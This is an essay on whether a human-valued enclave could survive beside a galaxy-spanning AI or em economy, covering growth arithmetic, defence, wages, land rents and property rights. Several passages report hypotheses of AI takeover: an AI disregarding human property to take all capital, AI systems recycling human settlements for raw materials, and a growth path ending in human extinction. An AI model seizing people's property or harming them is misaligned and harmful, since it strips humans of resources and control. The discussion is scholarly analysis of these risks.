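# Could a Human-Valued Enclave Survive Beside a Galaxy-Spanning Economy with Different Values?

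## What the question asks and what would count as survival

Suppose that a few million years from now machines have settled most of the Milky Way. Nearly every star has a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors that captures much of its output, and the owners use most of that energy to grow by building more collectors, computers and ships. In one solar system, people instead devote a good part of their starlight to raising children, music, worship and forests that nobody harvests. Their neighbours could use the same light for something that grows faster. The question is whether such a place could last, and what kind of survival would be worth caring about.

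An enclave is a region whose inhabitants spend resources on what humans value, even where this slows growth. The rival economy is the larger economy around it, run by AI, emulated minds or self-replicating machines with other values. A single country, or the human part of an economy on Earth, could face the same problem on a smaller scale and much sooner.

Philosophers have worried about this for some time. Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), contrasted eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness, play, love and other things worth having for their own sake, with fitness-maximisers, which give up everything that does not help them grow or reproduce. He sketched two dystopian scenarios in which fitness-maximisers win, and proposed as a remedy a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power and no outside competitor. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, returned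 to the problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*

### Why the rivals might grow faster than people

It takes about twenty years to raise a worker, and money does little to shorten the wait, but AI removes that limit. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes artificial labour as labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation. An AI system does a worker's tasks, but its owner can buy more of it, as with any machine, and can use its earnings to do so. In the paper's model, automation at first draws partly on the savings of human workers, whose incomes it may be eroding. Automation breakaway occurs when saving out of the income from physical capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that further automation needs. The model defines this condition but does not forecast that it will be met. An economy past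 that point no longer depends on people's savings, and if automation runs to completion, it does not depend on their work either. An enclave beside such an economy could not rely on its usefulness to protect it.

The population of emulated minds would grow by copying. A whole-brain emulation, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain, which its owner can duplicate and speed up. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which matches the brain's outputs without reproducing their causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense. If a user asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Once one emulated engineer exists, making a second requires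 only a file transfer and a computer to run it. If owners keep copying for as long as a copy earns more than it costs, the result is a Malthusian state, in which population grows until typical income only just covers upkeep.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The startup Eon Systems announced in 2026 that it had connected an emulated fruit-fly brain of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A human brain has some 86 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes human emulation as plausible within a few decades, but not within a few years.

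Proposed self-replicating machines vary widely in size. Molecular nanotechnology, at the small end, would use machines that build with atomic precision and could copy themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from a more ordinary machine, a robot that earns a 200% annual return and so pays for itself in less than six months. If the robot population grew only by reinvesting its own earnings, it could then double in a matter of months. Living things suggest that much faster rates are physically possible. Duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* has a reported doubling time of under ten minutes.

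Von Neumann probes are at the large end. These spacecraft would build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. A front of such probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to cross the galaxy, which is more than ten billion years old. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the calculation to the whole universe. If fronts moved at that speed and the earliest launches came 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, probes would by now have reached half the universe if launches happened more often than about once per million galaxies. Since Earth is still here, Kipping takes this mainly as a sign that such launches must be very rare. The calculations also make the opening scenario less fanciful than it sounds, because once somebody starts, settling a galaxy takes little time by astronomical standards.

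None of this settles whether an enclave has to grow slowly. Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what those values are about. People could likewise be incompetent workers and still own AI systems that earn, build and fight for them. This picture relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, the hope that agents with good values can copy any rival's methods and so have no built-in disadvantage.

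Carlsmith doubts that agents with good values can always keep up by copying their competitors' strategies. His main counterexample is the locust, an agent that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even paperclips, would not copy that. Agents with good values may also have more familiar handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, stopping to reflect before acting, and having frail biological bodies to protect.

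### Two senses of being outcompeted

Bostrom noticed that "outcompeted" can mean two things. A group can lose what it holds until it dies out. Or it can keep everything it holds, and even grow richer, while its share of the whole shrinks because others grow faster.

Take two economies of equal size, an enclave that grows at 1% a year and a rival that grows at 10%. After *t* years the enclave's share of the total is

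share = 1.01^t / (1.01^t + 1.10^t)

After a century, the enclave has 2.7 times its starting wealth and the rival has nearly 13,800 times its own. Although the enclave has grown richer every year, it holds about one part in 5,000 of the total. From then on, its share halves roughly every eight years.

The enclave's share of the total economy shrinks only if its rival grows faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with present-day economies: if one is eight times the size of another and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. How much faster the rival might grow is disputed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published scenarios in which AI adds about 0.12 percentage points to annual growth, or raises it to 18%, or to 30% and beyond. If the enclave starts the same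 size as its rival and grows 1% a year, then after a century it holds 47% of the total if the rival grows 1.12% a year, and less than one part in five million if the rival grows 18% a year.

Growth might also speed up with size. Forethought considers a hyperbolic path, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. On this path the larger economy always grows faster, so its lead widens even if both economies have identical values. But Forethought adds that when economies trade, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, and that followers can copy technology the leader had to invent. An enclave that trades and copies may therefore fall behind much more slowly than the formula implies.

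The race also cannot go on indefinitely, because ten per cent growth for a thousand years multiplies output by about 10^41, and no plausible supply of matter and energy would support that. When growth stops, each party's share depends on the resources it holds. Forethought argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the resources of space while it is ahead. The two senses can give very different results for the solar-system enclave. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so people who collected the Sun's whole output would have over a billion times the Earth's present supply, while holding only one of the galaxy's more than a hundred billion stars.

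Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe both outcomes in economic terms. In their "dual" economy, autonomous AI respects human property and both sides accumulate capital. The human economy continues but is relatively stagnant, and its share of the total tends to zero. But the two economies share a finite planet and may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. A sufficiently capable AI could then disregard human property rights and take all the capital.

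A shrinking share matters to an enclave partly because it can lead to outright loss. Whether it does depends on defence dominance, meaning that taking territory takes far more resources than holding it. In the worked example, a rival that devoted 1% of its wealth to conquest after a century would be spending about fifty times everything the enclave owned. The enclave would need a defensive advantage of more than fifty to one to hold on, and the required advantage would grow each decade while the growth gap lasted. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence dominance in space was perhaps 80% likely, though Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people assert it.

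### What would count as survival

The least demanding standard for survival is that the inhabitants stay alive, as animals in a well-run reserve do. A stronger standard is that they govern themselves, which means making their own laws, deciding who may enter and choosing what to do with their resources. The third is that their values persist, so that whoever controls the enclave in the far future still cares about roughly what its founders cared about.

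Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another. An enclave could keep its borders and its parliament for ten thousand years while each generation cared a little less about anything except growth. Conversely, Carlsmith's separation of labour from values allows for machines that keep serving human ends under somebody else's rule, or after the last human has died. People would disagree about whether that counts as a kind of survival.

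Success also depends on what the enclave's people value. If they want good lives for a population of fixed size, the enclave can fully succeed with one solar system, however small a share of the galaxy that is, as long as they are safe. If they think that more flourishing is always better, every star that goes to a locust is a loss, and they could judge the galaxy almost entirely a failure even if their own stars were secure.

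### Five ways to fail

An enclave could go under in at least five ways.

1. Attack. The rival economy, or some faction within it, conquers or destroys the enclave.
2. Dispossession. The enclave loses its resources without a war, through rents, debts, taxes, sales it later regrets, or courts that stop recognising its titles.
3. Conversion from within. The inhabitants, or the machines that work for them, come to want what the rival wants. The slow form is value drift, unintended change in what a person, society or machine cares about over time. Persuasion and emigration could act faster.
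4. Joining the race. To keep up, the enclave gives up whatever slows it down, until it differs from its rival only in name.
5. Exclusion. Others claim the cosmic commons, the matter and energy in space that nobody yet owns, before the enclave gets there.

Attack and dispossession take away what the enclave holds, while exclusion deprives it only of its share. If the enclave is converted or joins the race, it may keep both its territory and its wealth, and an outside observer who measured only those would conclude that it had survived.

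The remedies also conflict with each other. Heavy spending on weapons guards against attack but also draws the enclave into the race. Closed borders may slow conversion, but they cut the enclave off from the trade and borrowed technology that would help it keep up. Treaties could help where both sides would rather stop, as in an ordinary arms race. But Carlsmith argues that locusts would not want to stop, because they like building weapons and burning resources, so there is no bargain to offer them.

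### Where AI stands, and what the evidence can show

In late 2026, AI agents carry out long, skilled tasks, but no economy runs without people. In September, Growiec and colleagues cited an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months, but they called AI's economic effects beyond narrow uses such as coding disappointing so far. Nobody has observed the kind of rival economy considered here, so all the evidence about one is indirect.

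Philosophical argument can establish whether competition alone would defeat the enclave or whether some further premise is needed, but not how likely that premise is. Economic models trace wages, rents and ownership, assuming that the rules hold. Whether they would hold is a separate question, and Forethought, for instance, explicitly sets aside military intervention. Growth figures would provide little warning. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which growth stays at 5% a year until everyone dies.

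Models of space settlement estimate how soon rivals would arrive and how much territory they might leave unsettled. Some of these models assume from the start whether an enclave could survive. Kipping's model, for example, assumes that every galaxy an expanding front reaches permanently stops containing observers, which rules out an enclave. Physical and engineering calculations show the limits of what attackers and defenders could do, but not what they would choose to do.

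Evolutionary theory and the laboratory competitions that test it show which types spread under given conditions, but mostly among organisms that cannot negotiate or plan ahead. History offers cases of real communities living beside stronger neighbours, but those neighbours were human too, and often wanted them as workers, converts or taxpayers. The historical record is also short. Carlsmith makes this objection to the belief that liberal societies compete best, which rests on about a century of data. Only experiments with AI agents let us observe machines competing, and they use artificial settings and small stakes. We can use institutional analysis to work out what a treaty or a property regime would need in order to hold, and who would gain by breaking it, but no human institution has lasted even a hundredth of the time it would take to settle a galaxy.

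## The philosophical argument that an enclave must lose

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom gave two reasons to distrust the "Panglossian" view that evolution, having led from unconscious microbes to creatures with language and reason, will go on producing better things. First, past progress may have been luck. Even if life on almost every planet died out before it produced anyone able to think about the matter, the few thinkers who did arise would still look back on unbroken progress. Second, even if the progress was not luck, nothing guarantees that it will continue. He also described two futures in which evolution still produces complex, intelligent things, while most or all of what people care about disappears.

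### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

In the first future, people have copied their minds into computers, and engineers have learned to split a mind into modules that can work with modules from other minds. An uploaded shopkeeper can rent a module to do her arithmetic, another to put her thoughts into words, and a third to run her personal life in line with her goals. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves. Bostrom compared them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans, and he expected more efficient uploads to outcompete them. If this goes far enough, only a network of specialised parts remains, perhaps far more intelligent than anything alive now but with no conscious being in it. Bostrom accepted that this might not happen, because a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind might turn out to be an efficient way to organise thought,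 but he saw no good reason to count on that.

The workers in the second future stay conscious but lose nearly everything else. People joke, dance, fall in love and play games because those tendencies helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Among minds that can copy themselves, a willingness to do drab, repetitive work without a break, to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, might spread instead. Such workers would not obviously be miserable, and Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warned against settling that question by imagining how we would feel in their place. But he had argued in 2004 that their world would be very poor even if they were conscious, because most of what gives life its value would be missing.

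Whether selection would go that far is a question for evolutionary theory, but suppose it would, and that one country or solar system resists. It taxes its most productive workers and spends the money on music, leisure and friendship, so that people who care about those things are no longer at a disadvantage inside its borders. A neighbour that does not pay this subsidy can put the same resources into growth. Bostrom concluded that powers without the subsidy would outperform one that pays it in the long run, so he looked to a singleton instead.

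He also pointed out that expecting defeat can do damage well before any defeat happens. If the enclave's leaders expect to lose in two hundred years, they may drop the subsidy now, while they are still strong enough to compete. Their people could then lose their way of life even if the forecast is wrong. A persuasive argument that enclaves must lose might therefore end an enclave that would have survived.

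### Alexander's walled garden

The blogger Scott Alexander took up the same worry in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses the name for any competition in which people gain an edge by giving up something they value. Once their rivals give it up too, they lose the edge and are still without the thing they valued.

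One of his examples is an island of rats. The first rats to arrive have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. A few generations later there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and some die in every generation. A sect that abandons art to spend more time finding food loses slightly fewer members than the others. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

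Another blogger, Warg Franklin, had hoped that civilisation could escape this pressure at least locally. In a passage that *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, he wrote that people might only manage to "carve out a small walled garden for ourselves". Alexander liked the idea but thought it was doomed. He replied that even if the garden's inhabitants keep out dangerous ideas, make their economy serve human interests, and refuse to work on bioweapons, nanotechnology or strong AI, nobody outside has agreed to do the same. Foreign armies, diseases, ideas or businesses could still ruin the garden, as could a catastrophe that began abroad. The inhabitants can therefore lose, compete as outsiders do, or spend more and more of their resources on defence.

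It is easy to work out how quickly the wall could become unaffordable. Take again an enclave that grows at 1% a year and a rival that starts at the same size and grows at 10%. The rival spends 1% of its wealth on conquest, and defence is ten times as effective as attack, so the enclave must spend a tenth of what the rival spends. At the start this is 0.1% of the enclave's wealth. It is 1% after 27 years and 10% after 54, and after 81 years the wall takes everything. More generally, if the rival devotes a fraction *m* of its wealth to conquest and defenders have an advantage of *d* to one, the money runs out after

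t = ln(d / m) / ln(1.10 / 1.01) years

Because *d* is inside a logarithm, making the defensive advantage a hundred times larger gives the enclave only another 54 years. In practice the enclave would do worse, because spending on defense would leave it less money to invest in growth.

But the formula also assumes endless growth. Once growth stops, an enclave with a large enough defensive advantage could stay safe on a fixed budget. The timing depends heavily on the growth gap. If the rival grew at 1.1% a year instead of 10%, the wall would take about 7,000 years to consume the enclave's whole economy, which by then would have multiplied by about 10^30. All the starlight in the galaxy is only about 10^24 times the power humanity uses today, so growth would probably have stopped long before that point.

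Alexander's gardeners also handicap themselves by refusing to build strong AI or nanotechnology, so they must face both technologies without having their own. The people in Carlsmith's picture are in a much better position because they own AI systems that earn and fight for them.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Bostrom nor Alexander writes out every step. With the gaps filled in, their shared argument looks something like this:

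1. Human values cost growth. A community that spends resources on them grows more slowly than one that does not.
2. Faster growth becomes the power to take. Sooner or later the faster grower can seize what the slower one holds, at a price it can afford.
3. Rivals will use that power.
4. Nothing outside the enclave restrains them.
5. Therefore, the enclave loses what it holds.

If human values do not slow growth, the enclave keeps pace and the rest of the argument does not apply. *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze*, a reply to Alexander, suggests one way these values might even help growth. It treats myths and shared beliefs as the source of large-scale cooperation. For example, two Catholics who have never met can pool their money to build a hospital because they believe the same story. A community that purged itself of everything apparently useless might therefore become weaker.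 This is plausible for humans, but I don't expect it to carry over easily to machines, since a million copies of one program may not need a shared story to work together.

Competition may also be too weak to eliminate every group with a disadvantage. *Moloch and multi-level selection* summarises Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander, which is that perfect competition does not exist in the real world and that conditions keep changing, so no strategy stays optimal for long. That would help an enclave whose way of life makes it slightly less competitive, but probably not one that gives up most of its growth.

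The rat analogy is misleading about the step from growth to taking. No rat owns any part of the island, so whatever one sect eats is lost to the others, and a sect that outgrows its neighbour also starves it. If one colony had a good fence and enough food inside it, its rats could go on making art however many others lived outside. Their share of the island's rats could fall from a half to a thousandth, and they would still have as much to eat. A shrinking share leads to loss only if the rats outside can get through the fence, choose to, and nobody stops them.

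The fence does not protect the colony from its own birth rate, though. *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who points out that some groups, such as the Hutterites, already grow much faster than their neighbours, and argues that such groups will eventually outgrow any economy. He expects most of our distant descendants to end up in a Malthusian state unless strong central controls prevent it. An enclave would need such controls inside its own borders.

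The rivals might use their power against the enclave. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), which builds on Bostrom's outsourcers, warns that AI systems that need not respect human life and property may defeat those that protect people, and then recycle human settlements for raw materials. But *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* attributes much of Alexander's pessimism to an apparent assumption that everyone is completely selfish, and suggests that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. Mild goodwill could do much to protect the enclave, because the rival gives up less by sparing it as the enclave's share shrinks. After a century in the worked example, the rival would give up about one part in 5,000 of the total.

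Alexander answers that nobody directs competition, so nobody can set a reserve aside. This has some force if the rival economy consists of many competitors, since any one of them could attack. But that competitor would still need a reason to attack the enclave, and seizing a poor, well-defended enclave may take more resources than it yields. The other competitors may also object to one of them growing richer by conquest, and an alliance or a singleton could forbid it.

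The argument needs four premises, which makes it weaker than it first sounds. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time. But a long time span strengthens the argument, because an attack has to succeed only once. An enclave with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each century would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years. To survive that long, it would need its risk to decline over time, not just start low.

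The four premises also leave out conversion. An enclave can lose its members to foreign ideas without losing its land, but it can also convert outsiders. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, American Christians who aim to have as many children as possible. Its members calculated that if they had eight children per family and everyone else had two, they could grow from 2% of the population to half in three generations. But they admitted in their own article that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a family with eight children keeps fewer than two in the church, and the movement shrinks. A slow-growing culture can therefore outlast a fast-growing one by winning over the other's children, although this would be little help against machines that copy their values exactly.

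### Hanson's defence of competition

Hanson, who has written at length about economies of emulated minds, thinks Alexander blames competition for far too much. He sees no evidence or theoretical proof that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value. Competition has shaped life on Earth for four billion years and brains for at least half a billion, and he thinks the lives of creatures with brains, including the roughly hundred billion humans so far, have on average been worth living.

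Hanson grants that values will change, but he can accept modest change. Suppose our descendants mostly communicate by text and come to care less about sound, so that music becomes a niche taste and they enjoy other arts instead. Hanson does not find this terrible, and he asks whether Alexander wants to preserve particular styles of music or something more general. He predicts that competition will eventually produce descendants who value reproduction directly and in the abstract. They sound much like Bostrom's fitness-maximisers, except that Hanson sees no good reason to expect creatures who value their own experiences to die out.

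His historical evidence is weakest on this point. Animals that feel pleasure and play did well under competition when brains grew in bodies and nobody could redesign them. Alexander is worried about minds that can edit themselves, and none have existed in the half a billion years that brains have been evolving. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases a related argument by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that evolution or training produced it. If they are right, the history of evolved brains offers little reassurance about redesigned ones.

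Hanson is more persuasive about the remedy. Alexander wants a single superintelligent AI to rule on behalf of human values. Hanson fears that such a ruler could go wrong from the start, or could decay, destroy itself or forbid expansion, with no competitor left to replace it. He argues that competition at the largest scale has been the only robust cure for this kind of decay. In an interview on The Trajectory, a podcast about what might succeed humanity, he warned that our civilisation is losing its capacity to adapt and will probably give way to a more adaptive successor. An enclave faces the same danger, because even if it were perfectly protected from outsiders, bad institutions could last until it collapsed from within.

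None of this shows that an enclave would fall. Hanson argues that in a competitive world, adopting conservative values in one place does not make them prevail everywhere. They might still survive in that one place.

### Do the fitter deserve to win?

Bostrom's account of fitness suggests that the winner of a fair competition doesn't necessarily deserve to win. Some people would assume otherwise, and so accept the whole argument without regret. But fitness depends on the environment, which includes laws and subsidies. In a society that pays well for music, musicians are fit. Winning under one set of rules therefore shows only that the winner suited those rules. An economy of mindless outsourcers could win even if it contained nobody who benefits.

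In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also considered a superintelligence that wants to fill the universe with pleasure, an aim that might really be better than ours. If it set aside the Milky Way for people, it would still have about a hundred billion other galaxies. Even someone who sided entirely with the superintelligence would have very little reason to want the enclave gone.

Each premise is open to evidence. Economic models, evolutionary theory and laboratory competition bear on whether human values reduce growth. Whether growth gives rivals the power to take what the enclave has depends on rents and prices, on who reaches unclaimed stars first, and on the physics and engineering of attack and defence. Evolutionary theory, history and experiments with AI agents bear on whether rivals would use that power. History and institutional analysis bear on whether anything outside the enclave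 could restrain them.

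## Economic models of wages, rents and ownership

An enclave's people could lose their livelihoods even if nobody attacks them or breaks the law. If machines do every job more cheaply than people and outbid them for all the farmland, someone who owns nothing may be unable to buy food. In several economic models of this situation, people who live by working do badly while people who own land or capital grow richer. The enclave's prospects then depend on what its people own and whether they can keep it.

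### How copying drives down wages

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is an emulated mind. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills but none of her possessions and would have to find its own clients. She might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its hardware, as long as its fees would repay the loan and leave enough to live on. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until fees fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

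Suppose that hardware rents for 10 a day and lawyers earn 100. Most emulated lawyers refuse to make copies that would earn less than 50, but a few will go as low as 12. Those few keep copying themselves until the wage falls to about 12, and by then nearly all lawyers are copies of them. The others' refusal has no effect on the wage. A single family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep wages up, but this fails once another family is willing to undercut it. Hanson expected lenders to speed up the copying by looking for capable people with low wage demands, since they would be the most likely to repay.

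In *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of renting hardware and utilities once roughly a thousand people have been scanned and engineers have found roughly a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Ems (brain emulations) on such wages work most of the time, though they need not feel hunger or pain.

Wages can fall in the same way without any emulated brains, provided that machines can do every job. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used the production function

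Y = A (H + U)^α K^β M^γ

where Y is output, A is technology, H is human labour, U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents set how much each input matters. While intelligent machines cost too much, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they become worth buying, investors buy them until the last one earns only enough to justify its price. A human who does the same work earns the same amount, so from then on wages follow the price of computers.

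Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years. Given his other figures, the economy grows 4.3% a year before intelligent machines arrive and 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. If both trends lasted for twenty years, wages would fall about a thousandfold while output grew about eight-thousandfold. People who owned a constant fraction of all capital would therefore become enormously rich, even though their labour would be nearly worthless.

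He also considered customers who insist on being served by a human. If their preference keeps the exponent on human labour at 0.05, a fifth of its original value, wages rise with output and the economy still doubles every 27 months. Carlsmith is skeptical of such hopes. He points out that people who expect a lasting demand for human priests and poets are assuming that other humans will still have the money to hire them.

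More recent models reach similar limits. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. As computing power grows, a worker's wage approaches the value of what the computers needed to replace her could produce elsewhere. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) are more hopeful about robots that replace workers less completely. In their main model, wages fall and later recover, but the recovery can take generations.

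Hanson expects biological humans to retire almost at once. Their skills would lose value, but land, shares and loans to ems would gain more, so anyone who had spread her savings widely could stop working and keep getting richer. Humans would own a shrinking fraction of total wealth, but the amount they owned would grow fast. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he adds that ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. That may not be long, because he expects the whole em era to last only a year or two by human clocks.

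### Why incomes cannot outrun population for ever

Most people today live well above subsistence because output has grown faster than people could have children. Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009) argues that this must end. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reproduces his arithmetic, which starts with ten billion people and an economy that doubles every fifteen years. In ten thousand years, output would multiply by 10^200. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Even after three thousand years, each atom would have to support one person. Energy would run short sooner, because if its use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

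A population can keep doubling until it runs out of resources. A thousand people whose numbers doubled every century would outnumber the galaxy's atoms after about 22,000 years. A few groups that kept growing like the Hutterites would eventually use up the available resources. Once the population grows faster than the economy, income per head falls until parents can no longer afford more children.

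The economist Bryan Caplan accepts this for biological humans but finds it much less alarming than it sounds. In *Good News About Subsistence*, he advises anyone worried about other people's birth rates to have fewer children and leave them land, shares or other assets that gain value as the population rises. Others will come to outnumber such a family, but as long as it replaces itself, it will not die out and its members can stay rich.

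Caplan's family is a very small enclave, and a country could follow the same plan. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list of ways to avoid universal poverty, includes nations that limit their own populations and have defences strong enough to keep out invaders and immigrants. Hanson replied there that this might keep typical incomes high inside those nations but would not do so for the world as a whole. High incomes inside its own borders are enough for an enclave, but it would have to control both births and immigration for as long as it wanted to stay rich. If its members could copy themselves, a decade of lax control might undo a thousand years of restraint.

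### Comparative advantage and the price of an acre

Many people take comfort from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an essay published by MIRI, the AI research institute he co-founded. Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 Freedonian buns, each country still has 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

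The example assumes that the Sylvanians have land and can stay alive. Trading leaves them better off than not trading, but they may still not earn enough to eat. Yudkowsky mentions horses, many of which were sent to glue factories after cars arrived because their work no longer paid for their hay. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that Freedonia gains more by trading with Sylvania than by taking its land.

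Suppose that an acre of land can either feed one person, who makes 1 unit of goods a year, or hold machines that make 1,000. The machines cost 200 units a year to run, so their owners can pay up to 800 for the acre, and if enough of them compete, the rent rises to 800. A landless person who earns 1 unit cannot pay it. She cannot buy her food either, because the farmer who grows it must also cover the rent. Even if machines could feed a hundred people from one acre, a year's food for each person would still cost 8 units, eight times her income.

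Her neighbour earns no more from his labour than she does, but he survives because he owns an acre where he can grow his own food. If he owned a second acre, he could rent it out for 800 times what he earns from his labour.

Ownership protects him less if his taxes rise with the price of his land. At an interest rate of 5%, an acre that rents for 800 units a year sells for about 16,000. A 1% property tax then comes to 160 a year. To pay it, he would have to rent out a fifth of the acre, and the rest would be too small to feed him. An enclave surrounded by a fast-growing economy could likewise lose the use of its land to a tax that once seemed trivial.

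*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explains why wages might stay this low. When humans are the only workers, wages below subsistence eventually rise, because some workers starve and employers have to compete for the rest. If AI can do all the work, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. New technology could keep wages up for a long time, but Barnett expects it to reach physical limits eventually, while land and energy stay scarce. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The forecast covers only wages, and people may also have income from dividends, benefits or charity.

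Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz built a formal model with a similar division between workers and owners in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, first circulated in 2017. In their model, machine labour is a perfect substitute for human labour. If the only other input is capital, new machine workers push wages down at first, but they also make factories and equipment more profitable. Investors build more of these until each worker has as much capital to work with as before, and wages recover. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, workers can lose permanently while landowners gain. Korinek and Stiglitz note that a government could tax the landowners' windfall and compensate workers without reducing the supply of land.

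In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), Korinek argued that machines would not need a human owner as a customer. He described both humans and AI agents as entities that use up scarce resources and supply services to the economy. In the extreme case, AI agents produce and use all of an economy's output. For instance, an AI-run mine could sell metal to an AI-run chip factory and buy chips from it. Such an economy could grow indefinitely without selling anything to people, and whatever it used would be unavailable to them.

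Some models are kinder to workers. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, machines can replace people entirely and yet make those who do work more productive. One formula with this property is

Y = (√K + √L)²

where K is capital, including AI, and L is human labour. Each worker earns 1 + √(K/L). With one unit of capital per worker, the wage is 2 and workers receive half of all income. With 10,000 units, the wage is 101 and workers receive 1%. They have become fifty times richer in terms of manufactured goods, even though their share has almost vanished.

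But this formula leaves out land. Output per worker has risen about 2,550 times, and if landowners collect a constant share of output, rents have risen by the same factor. A worker could then buy almost any gadget, but her wage would rent only a fiftieth as much land as before, too little for a garden. Trammell and Korinek warn in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that land and energy could stop growth even if neither has been an important constraint recently. An enclave would therefore be unwise to rely on a model that omits them.

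### Could the enclave's own AI keep it competitive?

If AI supplies all the labour, including work like the hired guard's in Carlsmith's example, the enclave's growth depends on how much its people spend on what they value, not on how well they work.

Imagine an enclave and a rival that each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 10% a year from equally good AI. The rival reinvests everything. If the enclave spends 2% of its wealth each year on music, children and forests, it grows at about 8%, and its wealth relative to the rival's halves roughly every 38 years. But suppose it spends a fixed 2 units a year, because its population is stable and its people have enough. After *t* years its wealth is

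W = 20 + 80 × 1.10^t

The rival has 100 × 1.10^t, so the enclave's wealth never falls below 80% of the rival's. The enclave has in effect set aside 20 units to pay for its way of life forever and invested the other 80 as the rival does. Human values need not slow growth for long if they are cheap to satisfy. But people who always want to spend a constant share of their wealth will keep falling further behind.

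This result depends on the enclave having AI as good as its rival's. Carlsmith notes that it may be harder to build AI that reliably pursues human values than AI that pursues something easier to measure. The enclave's scruples could also cost it money. If either handicap cut its return from 10% to 9.5%, its wealth relative to the rival's would halve about every 150 years, even if it spent very little. That matters little over a lifetime, but settling a galaxy would take long enough for it to matter a great deal.

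The enclave's wealth might not reach everyone in it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that once machines can replace workers, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily. An enclave could hold a large share of the world's wealth while most of its residents were in the same position as the landless person.

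### Would the owners keep what they own?

Hanson thinks humans would probably keep their property in an em economy. He compares them to today's retirees, whom we "rarely kill or steal from". *If Uploads Come First* asks why short people don't get together one night and kill all the tall ones, and answers that they might worry blond people would be next, and that some of their best friends are tall. Ems would similarly have reason to protect the courts and banks that secured human property if they used the same ones.

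Caplan finds Hanson's forecast comforting. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that the robots would dominate us no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, is also hopeful. In *Life after work*, it expects even small investments to pay for a comfortable retirement, but admits that people with almost nothing except their wages might starve.

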